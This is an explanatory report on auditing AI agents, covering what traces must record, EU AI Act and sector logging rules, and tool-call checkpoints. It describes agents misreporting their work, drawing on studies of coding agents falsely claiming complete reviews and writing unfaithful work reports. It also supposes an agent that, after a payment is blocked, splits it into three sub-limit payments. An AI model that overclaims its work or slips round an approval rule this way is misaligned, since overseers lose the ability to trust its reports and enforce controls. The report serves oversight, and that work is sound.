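# Auditability of AI agents: what must be recorded, and training that rewards traceable, rule-following work

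## What an audit of an AI agent asks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of outside software. After each call, the model reads the result and picks the next tool, until it determines that the task is done. Some tools only read a file or search a database, while others send e-mails, issue refunds or change a patient's record. Auditing an agent means establishing afterwards, from evidence, what it did, whether it followed the rules that applied and who is accountable for the result.

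A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the harness, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and result. The trace is the ordered record of a whole run, from the first request through tool calls, results, approvals and hand-offs to the final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "scaffold" as another word for the harness and "transcript" or "trajectory" for the trace. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses "harness" more broadly, for the full contract around the model. The narrower sense is more useful for auditing because software between the model and its tools can record or block a call.

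### A payment of 2,400 euros

Take an invented insurer whose claims agent leaves eight events in its trace:

1. A claims handler asks the agent to settle a claim.
2. The agent reads the claim file.
3. It queries the policy database.
4. It hands over to a second agent, which checks for fraud.
5. The fraud-check agent calls an outside service.
6. The claims agent tries to pay 2,400 euros, and the harness blocks the payment for lack of approval.
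7. A manager approves.
8. The payment goes out.

The insurer has a rule that payments above 1,000 euros need prior human approval. (Much of the literature calls such a requirement a "policy". The word already means an insurance contract in event 3, and in machine learning it means the model under training, so "rule" is safer.)

Judging by events 7 and 8, the agent probably followed the rule. But that conclusion assumes that the harness stored all eight events, that "a manager" was a person with the authority to approve, that the sum in event 8 was the sum the manager approved, and that nobody has edited the list since.

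### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its rules and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it and assigning responsibility. An insurer can therefore employ many auditors and still run an unauditable agent, if the harness kept no evidence for them to examine.

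Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability still matters with better-behaved models, they argue, because many failures start outside the model, as when a tool behaves differently, an outside service changes, or a person approves something. On their account, even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records. That seems right, if only because nobody could show afterwards that the model had behaved perfectly.

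The idea of an audit trail is older than AI agents. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a chronological record of system activities that is sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its results. Most of the difficulty is in determining what record is sufficient.

### The five parts of a verdict

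To say what sufficient evidence would be, Nian and colleagues start from the answer that an auditor has to give. A defensible audit ends in a verdict with five slots,

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

and each slot needs its own kind of evidence. For the payment in event 8 the slots look like this:

| Slot | Auditor's question | Answer for event 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s$, the action | What happened? | A payment of 2,400 euros |
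| $c$, the context | In what context? | After a fraud check, a blocked attempt and an approval |
| $\nu$, compliance | Did it comply? | Yes, if the manager's approval came first and covered this payment |
| $r$, responsibility | Who was responsible? | The payment tool, the claims agent and the claims handler, with the manager as approver |
| $\sigma$, integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Depends on how the insurer protects the trace |

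The formal model behind the verdict treats a run and its audit record as separate objects. A run is a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and some context. One function assigns each step to a phase of the run, and another assigns it a chain of responsibility, from whatever executed the step back to the person or body that started the run. The audit record consists of entries, each a partial view of one or more steps, and any mechanism that protects those entries from alteration. Audits go wrong where the record doesn't fully capture the run, which can happen in any of the five parts of a step.

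The first slot can easily fail even when the log has an entry for the action. If a harness writes only "payment tool called" for event 8, the auditor can't reconstruct the event because the amount and the payee are missing. Nian and colleagues give the case of a database call that appears in the log but can't be recovered, because the log omits its query and the data that came back.

Event 6 supplies context. In a similar example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text, tries again and gets human approval. If the record contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got round the rule. Similarly, if the insurer's claims agent had responded to the block by sending three payments of 800 euros, each would be below the limit and look unremarkable on its own. Only someone who could see the blocked attempt just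 before them would question them.

An auditor can find that a rule was kept, that it was broken, or that it is undecidable because the trace lacks a field needed to tell. Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition, which they describe as not deep, that a rule is undecidable if a required field is absent from every step that could have supplied it, however many events the log contains. For example, if the harness stores event 7 only as "approved", the auditor can't establish that a human gave the approval. The converse doesn't hold, because a rule can also be undecidable when the field appears somewhere in the trace. If the harness kept the amount in event 6 but dropped it from event 8, the auditor couldn't confirm that the manager approved the sum that left the account.

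In most real deployments, responsibility runs through a chain. For event 5, the chain runs from the outside service back through the fraud-check agent and the claims agent to the claims handler. A log that contains only the fraud-check agent's call identifies the immediate executor but not the claims agent or the claims handler. A complete record of the chain shows who took part, but the insurer or a court still has to decide how to divide the blame.

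An audit also checks the integrity of the trace, because the answers to the other four questions depend on it. If the trace sits in a database table that staff can edit, someone can insert event 7 after the fact, and all the other answers will look fine.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five questions are needed because a system can fail any one of them while passing the other four. They also argue that no others are needed, because proposed additions either reduce to one of the five (timeliness, for example, belongs under compliance) or, like privacy, limit how evidence is collected without being part of auditability. They concede that this argument is informal and that future kinds of agent might need more questions. The framework also covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as the insurer's approval rule. That excludes many real rules, such as "Do not disclose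 information that could identify the customer." Nian and colleagues define metrics for the five questions but acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system, so the questions are best treated for now as a well-argued checklist.

The verdict does not cover why the agent acted as it did. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, gives a reason to keep that question separate. Re-running a recorded sequence can confirm that the record matches what ran, but it can't establish the cause of a decision, or even that the recorder was honest. Liu also tested small neural networks on two simple control tasks, which are very different from a claims agent's work. In those tests, similar descriptions of past conduct were poor evidence of similar conduct later. The rules of behaviour that Liu extracted from the logs of separately trained networks overlapped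 substantially, yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance.

### Debugging logs and live monitoring

Most companies that run software already keep logs, so one may fairly ask why those won't do.

Developers keep traces for a different purpose than auditors do. The OpenAI guide is typical. It collects traces from a financial-analysis agent, turns feedback on them into repeatable tests, and uses the results to rank changes to the harness. A sample of runs is enough for that, and a few lost entries do little harm. An auditor investigating a disputed payment needs the complete record of that particular run, perhaps years later. The documentation for ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for computing infrastructure, makes the same distinction. It defines observability as monitoring and troubleshooting through telemetry,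 and says audit logs differ from ordinary application logs in their long retention periods and in the provider's duty to guarantee that every entry arrives. The undated documentation also says that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting logs and traces, lacks both a standard vocabulary for audit logs and delivery guarantees for them.

Nian and colleagues argue that audits are still needed alongside live monitoring, which has a better claim to replace them because it can stop harm, as event 6 illustrates. A blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from. They add that monitoring and auditing can share machinery, since a control that intercepts each tool call can also write the audit entry. In their survey of existing work, monitoring tools typically don't address responsibility or tampering.

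An article in the trade publication TechTarget discusses this gap in business software. A dashboard can show that an agent completed a step, but it can't prove that the agent should have. The article distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened, when, by whose action and whether it was approved, from a "decision trail", which also records the evidence available, what the human reviewer saw and who owned the decision. In event 7 at the insurer, the manager may have opened the claim file or seen only the agent's two-line summary, and the log shows the same "approved" either way.

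### What the harness records and what the model reports

Unlike the rest of the trace, that summary is a self-report, meaning text that the model writes about its own actions or reasons. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Event 8 can likewise be checked in several places. The agent may write "payment made" in its closing message, the harness records the payment call, its arguments and the payment system's reply, and the bank's ledger records the movement of the money. The harness record is better evidence than the message because the model doesn't write it, but it can also be wrong. If the payment system replies "accepted" and then drops the transfer, the trace will show a successful payment that never took place.

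A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers, is also self-report, even when the harness stores it word for word.

The gap between what an agent reports and what its logs record is now fairly well measured, at least for coding agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of mathematical proofs, and compared each final response with the recorded tool calls. The test was lenient. All the files fitted into each model's context window, one line unique to a file was enough to count it as touched, and nothing in the prompts encouraged concealment. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of those 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: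 in 409 the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

Models differed a good deal in how they misreported incomplete runs. Claude Fable 5 explicitly claimed full coverage in 73.6% of its incomplete runs and stayed silent about the gap in 1.9%. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 9.8% and stayed silent in 65.9%. A check only for false statements would pass most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

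Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one case, an agent reported a repair that would create any missing database tables. It had edited the code, but its routine discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and hitting the same errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from users' posts, puts agents' misreports of their own actions at 10.3%. People post about what went wrong, so that figure doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions.

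None of these rates carries over to insurance payments. They also can't be compared with one another, because Yang and colleagues count unsupported claims of any kind, while Smyth and colleagues count only misstatements about coverage. The rates do show that the agent's own account can't replace the harness record. An auditor will still want the self-reports, labelled as such. The auditor would judge the manager's approval very differently if the claims agent's summary had described the fraud check as clean when the outside service had returned a warning.

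Part of the explanation for such reports may lie in training. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the textbook form that Liu sets out, the model takes an action $a_\tau$ in a state $s_\tau$ at each step and receives a reward $r(s_\tau, a_\tau)$; training aims to raise the expected value of the return

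$$G_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{T} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, r(s_\tau, a_\tau),$$

where $T$ is the last step and the factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Whatever the reward leaves out, this process has no direct reason to improve. Yang and colleagues note that current rewards may favour correct code and responses geared to completion, while faithful reporting is harder to measure, and Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. If the claims agent's reward depended only on whether the claimant got the money, a run that waited for the manager and a run that split the payment into three would earn the same score, which is the case for putting traceability and rule-keeping into the reward as well.

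## What laws and sector rules require to be recorded

Rewarding an agent for leaving a good trace requires some agreement on what the trace should contain, and the law is the natural place to look for it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets logging requirements specifically for AI systems. Rules for brokers, drug makers, hospitals, airlines and carmakers predate AI agents, but they govern many of the records that agents now change.

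The AI Act splits its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. An insurer that buys a claims agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Agents aren't a separate class under the Act, so whether the duties apply to a particular agent depends on what it is for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, shows two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

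An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of the product laws that cover it or the purpose it serves. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Some medical software qualifies this way. Annex III lists purposes that make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, triaging emergency patients, pricing life and health insurance, and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

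The insurer's claims agent is probably not high-risk under Annex III, which covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the payment of claims. The agent's fraud check doesn't change this, because the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act therefore probably doesn't require logging for an agent that sends 2,400 euros out of a company's account, though it does for a simple model that prices health insurance.

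Article 6(3) narrows the class further by excluding systems with a listed purpose that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. An agent that assembles a file for a human caseworker might qualify. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and must register the system.

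Many agents are general-purpose products that their vendors don't market for any listed use. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including logging. A firm that uses a general office agent to review job applications could therefore become legally responsible for an event log it didn't design. The original provider must help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

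### What Article 12 requires in the log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. "Automatic" excludes logs that staff fill in by hand, but it doesn't distinguish the harness's record from the model's self-report, since a system can store either automatically.

The log must make possible a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". To that end it has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

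1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
2. helping the provider with post-market monitoring, meaning the collection and review of experience with the system after its release;
3. letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

All three concern the system's behaviour in general, whereas an auditor may have to judge a single disputed action. A log designed for the Act's purposes may help. The blocked payment in event 6 would plausibly belong in it, since a monitor would want to know about blocks. It is much less clear whether the log would also have to name the manager who approved the payment in event 7.

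artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the minimum log fields for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last field relates to Article 14(5), which normally forbids deployers to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Deployers of other high-risk systems must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, but Article 12 doesn't require those systems' logs to identify who exercised it.

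Article 12 also doesn't require the reasons for a decision to be recorded. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, but the deployer can write that explanation afterwards, and Article 12 doesn't require the deployer to log the information needed for it.

### Reading and keeping the logs

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret the logs. For an agent, the instructions would presumably include what each type of event means and which events the harness leaves out, though neither is explicit in the article.

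Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Both articles make an exception where other law provides otherwise, particularly data protection law, which can require earlier deletion. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, and this provision probably covers insurers.

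Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. A rejected job applicant might complain in the seventh month, when a deployer that had judged six months appropriate would no longer have the logs. By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, which covers a system's design, testing and known limitations, for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in year five could therefore have detailed documentation of an agent's design but no logs of what it did.

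Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's own control. With an agent, control is often divided. The vendor's servers may hold the model's inputs and outputs, the deployer's harness may hold the tool calls, and an outside service may hold its own record of event 5. Neither retention article requires anyone to combine these records. Article 25(4) comes closest, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of models, tools and services. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

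Article 21 lets national authorities demand access to a provider's logs by reasoned request. But Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not restrict who may alter a log before such a request, or require that alterations be detectable.

### Dates and draft standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date many web pages still give, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. High-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

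Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. This rule suits a lift or a scanner better than an agent, because a company that swaps its agent's language model, connects a new tool or rewrites the standing instructions must judge each time whether the change is significant.

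The Omnibus attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to the late arrival of technical standards. These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Two drafts deal with logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part is the logging standard prEN 18229-1, went out to the European standards bodies for enquiry as a draft dated May 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had just reached the final-draft stage.

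In early September, StandICT.eu's online catalogue still listed ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 as drafts. According to its entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. Its entry *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-1 as terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have the finished standard less than six months before the duty applies.

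The Omnibus mentions agents in a new Annex XIV, which lists the kinds of AI system that assessment bodies can apply to assess. The annex includes "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies not covered by any other code. This code defines which systems an assessor is designated to assess and adds no logging requirements for agents.

### Older record-keeping rules

Several industries have had detailed record-keeping duties for decades. US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 govern the books of securities brokers. The US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records that drug makers and others keep under the agency's rules. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, has a one-sentence standard on audit controls for hospitals, insurers and their contractors. US airline rules in 14 CFR Part 121 require flight data recorders,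 and UN Regulation No. 157 requires a data store in cars with automated lane keeping.

| Rule | What the record contains | Alteration | Retention | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, with fields listed only for remote biometric identification | No provision in these articles | At least six months | Not required |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Orders, trades, ledgers and business communications | Unalterable storage, or a full trail of changes that allows re-creation of the original | Mostly three or six years | Not required, but brokers must mark discretionary orders |
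| 21 CFR Part 11 | Date and time of operator actions that create, change or delete a record | Changes must not obscure earlier entries | As long as the underlying record | Not in Part 11; some related rules require a reason for each change |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | General duty to protect health information; no specific rule for logs | No period specified for logs | Not required |
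| 14 CFR Part 121 | Flight parameters such as airspeed, heading and control positions | Erasure of up to one hour of the oldest data, for testing | Last 25 operating hours; longer after an accident | Not required |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Activation, override, requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Protection against manipulation; oldest entries overwritten first | Depends on storage capacity and national law | A coded reason, where the regulation lists one |

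Among the rules in the table, the SEC's come closest to a usable model for event 8. A broker must record each customer order's terms, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the employee responsible for the account. If the broker used its own discretion instead of following the customer's instruction, the order ticket must show that. A payment agent's trace could similarly show whether a person set the sum or the agent worked it out. The SEC long required brokers to store electronic records on media that nobody could rewrite or erase. Under amendments it adopted in 2022, a broker may instead keep a complete, time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies.

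Part 11 has a similar rule on changes and adds one about approvals. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. If the insurer's manager had signed event 7 this way, an auditor would know who approved the payment and in what capacity.

Part 11 leaves it to the rules that require a record to set how long it must be kept and whether it must give reasons. For finished medicines, manufacturers must generally keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires. In laboratory safety studies, anyone who changes an entry must give the reason for the change, but that reason doesn't explain why the laboratory ran the experiment as it did.

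HIPAA requires hospitals and other covered bodies to use mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, so somebody has to look at the logs. It lets each organisation decide which activity to record and in what detail. The Security Rule separately requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but it doesn't specify that this includes every system log. HIPAA comes closest to requiring a recorded reason in its Privacy Rule, under which a hospital that accounts to a patient for certain disclosures must include a brief statement of purpose. Disclosures for treatment, payment and ordinary operations are exempt, so most of what a hospital's agent does would be exempt too.

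Aviation regulations leave almost no discretion over what a flight data recorder records and when. It runs continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and for newer airliners the regulation lists 88 parameters, so investigators know in advance what data they will have. The airline needs to keep only the last 25 hours of operation, though after a serious accident it must preserve the data for at least 60 days. The recorder shows that a pilot moved a control but not why. A separate cockpit voice recorder often shows why, because crews talk to each other as they work. An agent's chain of thought differs from that conversation because it is self-report, whereas pilots talk in order to fly the aircraft.

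Of these rules, only UN Regulation No. 157 requires a machine to record a reason for its own actions. The reason is a code from a fixed list, attached to a handful of events. When the car asks the driver to take over, for instance, the code distinguishes a planned event from a system failure or an absent driver. An investigator can learn from these codes why the system gave up control, but not why it chose a particular gap in traffic. The entry also identifies the software version, which an agent's auditor would want too.

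These rules are mostly written for human actors. The record attributes each action to a person, such as a broker's employee, a drug maker's operator or a driver, or to a single machine under that person's supervision. If an agent works through a clerk's account, a Part 11-style audit trail may name the clerk for every entry the agent made.

### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report has no legal force, but it gives a more specific list. The third of its ten principles is auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it.

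The companion report divides the work among three parties:

- Agent developers build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It should also capture "reasoning traces", which include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers also build an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them.
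- Deployers configure the logging for their own setting, protect the logs, make tampering evident, and use the data for alerts and incident response.
- Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, keeps the audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

This principle goes further than any rule in the table because rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents are reasons, or at least the raw material for them. But much of that material can only come from the model's own text, so it has the weakness of any self-report, and the principle doesn't rank it below the record of tool calls. The duty on the orchestrator is also new. At the insurer, it would fall on whoever runs the hand-over from the claims agent to the fraud-check agent in event 4, where a delegation chain is easy to lose track of. The AI Act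 covers that hand-over only through the written agreement between provider and supplier.

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. Their evidence includes a Chinese framework that tells operators of large-model services to log system and user activity, the OECD's principle of traceability, and Article 12. Of the three features, the wording of Article 12 includes only automatic logging, and reconstructing a whole chain of decisions is a much stronger demand than recording events relevant to monitoring. Bengio and colleagues may be right about what regulators are aiming for, but they overstate what EU law requires a provider to build.

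### Vehicles, power, robots and networks

In their July 2026 review, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues examine agents in four engineering fields: power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They treat accountability and auditability as one of five dimensions of trustworthiness, which they say requires traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned rules, documented changes to the agent's memory, human override, and clear boundaries of responsibility. They argue that the four fields face the same problem but describe it in different terms, and they want a common assurance framework modelled on the graded certification of aircraft and cars.

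The law treats vehicles, power, robotics and communications separately. The rules only partly support the view that vehicles are well covered, with end-to-end traceability duties that agents in the other three fields lack.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated vehicles to have a recorder that stores a defined list of events, times and software versions. It covers changes of control, emergencies and failures, but not the perception and planning between them, so the record is not end-to-end. The AI Act adds little for now. Cars, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and certain drones come under product laws in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) most of the Act, including Article 12, does not apply to them. Under the Omnibus, the sector laws are expected to include equivalent requirements "in due course".

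AI systems used as safety components in electricity supply are on the Annex III list, so Article 12 will apply to them directly from December 2027. In North America, mandatory grid-reliability standards already require utilities to keep security logs for important control systems, generally for 90 days, and to record the sequence in which circuit breakers open and close at designated points. The breaker records wouldn't show whether an agent had asked for a breaker to be opened, how it had assessed the state of the grid, or who had given it permission.

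The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making of their software safety systems and retain it for a year. This is closer to a record of reasons than anything in Article 12 of the AI Act, though it covers only safety functions and its purpose is to show an authority that the machine complies. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union moved machinery to Section B and told the European Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 12 and the provider's duty in Article 19 to keep logs. The instruction doesn't cover the deployer's duty in Article 26, so a factory that runs a robot may have a lighter obligation than the robot's manufacturer.

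The gap seems to exist for communication networks. Annex III includes safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", but a new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems that only optimise performance or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that reroutes traffic to save capacity would therefore be excluded, unless its failure could, for instance, cut off emergency calls. The same test applies to an agent that schedules power plants to reduce costs.

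The contrast between vehicles and everything else is therefore overstated. Vehicles have the clearest list of events to record, robots have the most direct requirement to record decisions, and electricity is the most likely to be covered by Article 12. Al-Refai and colleagues' own list, which includes tool use, memory changes and overrides, goes beyond what any of these sectors must record.

### What the rules leave open

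*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 where people and high-risk AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, and can't be seen in any single model output. The paper proposes a minimum set of extra entries: each transfer of authority, the system's declared role and the role it actually played, the points where a person exercised oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, indications of what an answer was based on, and who was responsible for the final decision. It applies the scheme to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot.

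This is persuasive as a description of what auditors need, but more doubtful as a reading of the law. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and one can argue that a hiring agent's purpose calls for a record of who made the decision. A provider can answer that the article lists such a field only for biometric identification. The finished standards may settle the point, but their published summaries describe the standards' scope and don't list the fields.

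Suppose the insurer's agent were high-risk, and its log held a time, a tool name and a success code for each of the eight events. The insurer could say that this lets it monitor the system. But the log would not show whether the insurer's own rule on payments above 1,000 euros had been followed, because it would contain neither the amount nor the approver. The older rules would supply some of the missing details if they applied. A broker's order ticket would include the amount and the responsible employee, and a Part 11 signature would include the manager's name. No rule examined here would require the insurer to keep the outside service's fraud warning, the summary the manager read, or a record of the chain from the claims handler through both agents to the payment.

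None of these rules defines a complete agent trace or gives a test for whether a trace is missing parts. For now, the organisation that runs an agent has to choose most of the fields itself.

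## Recording who acted, when and on whose authority

An organisation that has to choose its own fields must also choose which software fills them in. An action record is a trace entry that describes one event. When the model requests a tool call, the harness writes an entry, adding details the model can't reliably supply, such as the time, the agent's identity and the run the request belongs to. It then passes the request on. When the tool replies, the harness adds the result to the same entry or a new one.

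### Three places to record

The insurer can take its entries from the model's own notes, the agent framework, or a checkpoint that every tool call must pass before it runs. The framework and the checkpoint are both part of the harness, but they record different things.

Only the model's notes can contain reasons, such as why the claims agent settled on 2,400 euros or which alternatives it dropped. The notes are self-reported, though, so an auditor can't rely on them alone. They also omit whatever the harness did without telling the model, such as resending a request after a network fault. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a server treat the model's stated reason as a claim and check it against information the server controls, including the authorised purpose, a trusted register of tools and the current rules. If the claims agent wrote "the manager has approved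 this payment", the server would look for the approval before allowing the call.

The agent framework is the library that runs the agent's loop, in which it sends text to the model, reads the request that comes back and calls the matching function. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable pattern for logging in the framework. The developer marks a function, and the audit code runs before it, after it and whenever it fails. Logging at this level can capture calls to the language model itself, retries, and hand-offs between agents in the same program, many of which never reach an outside tool. It misses any function the developer forgot to mark. It also runs inside the agent's own program, so a fault or attack that corrupts the agent can corrupt the log too. Entries can also be incomplete. In Yu's sample code, the entry before a call gives the time and the session,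 but the entry for a failure leaves both at default values, so an auditor would see that something had failed but not in which run.

A checkpoint is separate software between the agent and its tools. It records each request as sent, regardless of how the model's output describes it, and can refuse the request. It doesn't record the model's reasons, steps that involve no tool, what the tool does after accepting a call, or calls that reach the tool by another route. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the checkpoint runs on a different machine from the agent and the agent holds no keys. If the payment system accepts only the checkpoint's key, the agent can't make a payment without leaving a log entry. The checkpoint also logs each authentication result, so there is a record of a rejected log-in even if no tool call follows.

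### The Aegis checkpoint

Nian and colleagues cite a checkpoint called Aegis as their evidence that this kind of recording is practical. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that the checkpoint modifies the client library the agent uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool request, Aegis pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and data leaks, and checks the request against the operator's rules.

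The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, who sees the tool name, the full arguments and the signs of risk. The agent pauses during the review, which times out after five minutes. Five minutes may be enough for a suspicious database command, but a manager who has to open a claim file before approving 2,400 euros could easily need longer.

For each call, Aegis stores the tool name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision (allowed, blocked, held or approved). It signs each entry so that later changes can be detected. With these fields, an auditor could read the sum in event 8 and see that the block in event 6 came before it.

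Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Users would hardly notice, since a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But Yuan and colleagues tested a local deployment, and a gateway in another data centre would add network time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a much shorter delay for its own checks, about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call. That figure comes from one laptop, with no test under heavy load, and is mostly the time taken to check signatures, whereas the Aegis figure includes a network request and the content scan.

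Aegis raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries whose conditions contained an "or", which resembles a common attack. An agent that mostly queries databases could therefore trigger false alarms more often. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks that its developers had assembled from known techniques, but this is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. Two of the three developers also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

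Aegis records the immediate actor and the session but not the full delegation chain, and for the question of authority this gap matters more than the delay and the false alarms. Nian and colleagues list capturing the whole chain as an open problem, because separate frameworks don't share a format for events. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another checkpoint with a similar gap, since none of the seven fields in its entries names a person. The fields cover the time, the agent, the tool, a fingerprint of the arguments, the layer that decided, the verdict and a link to the previous entry.

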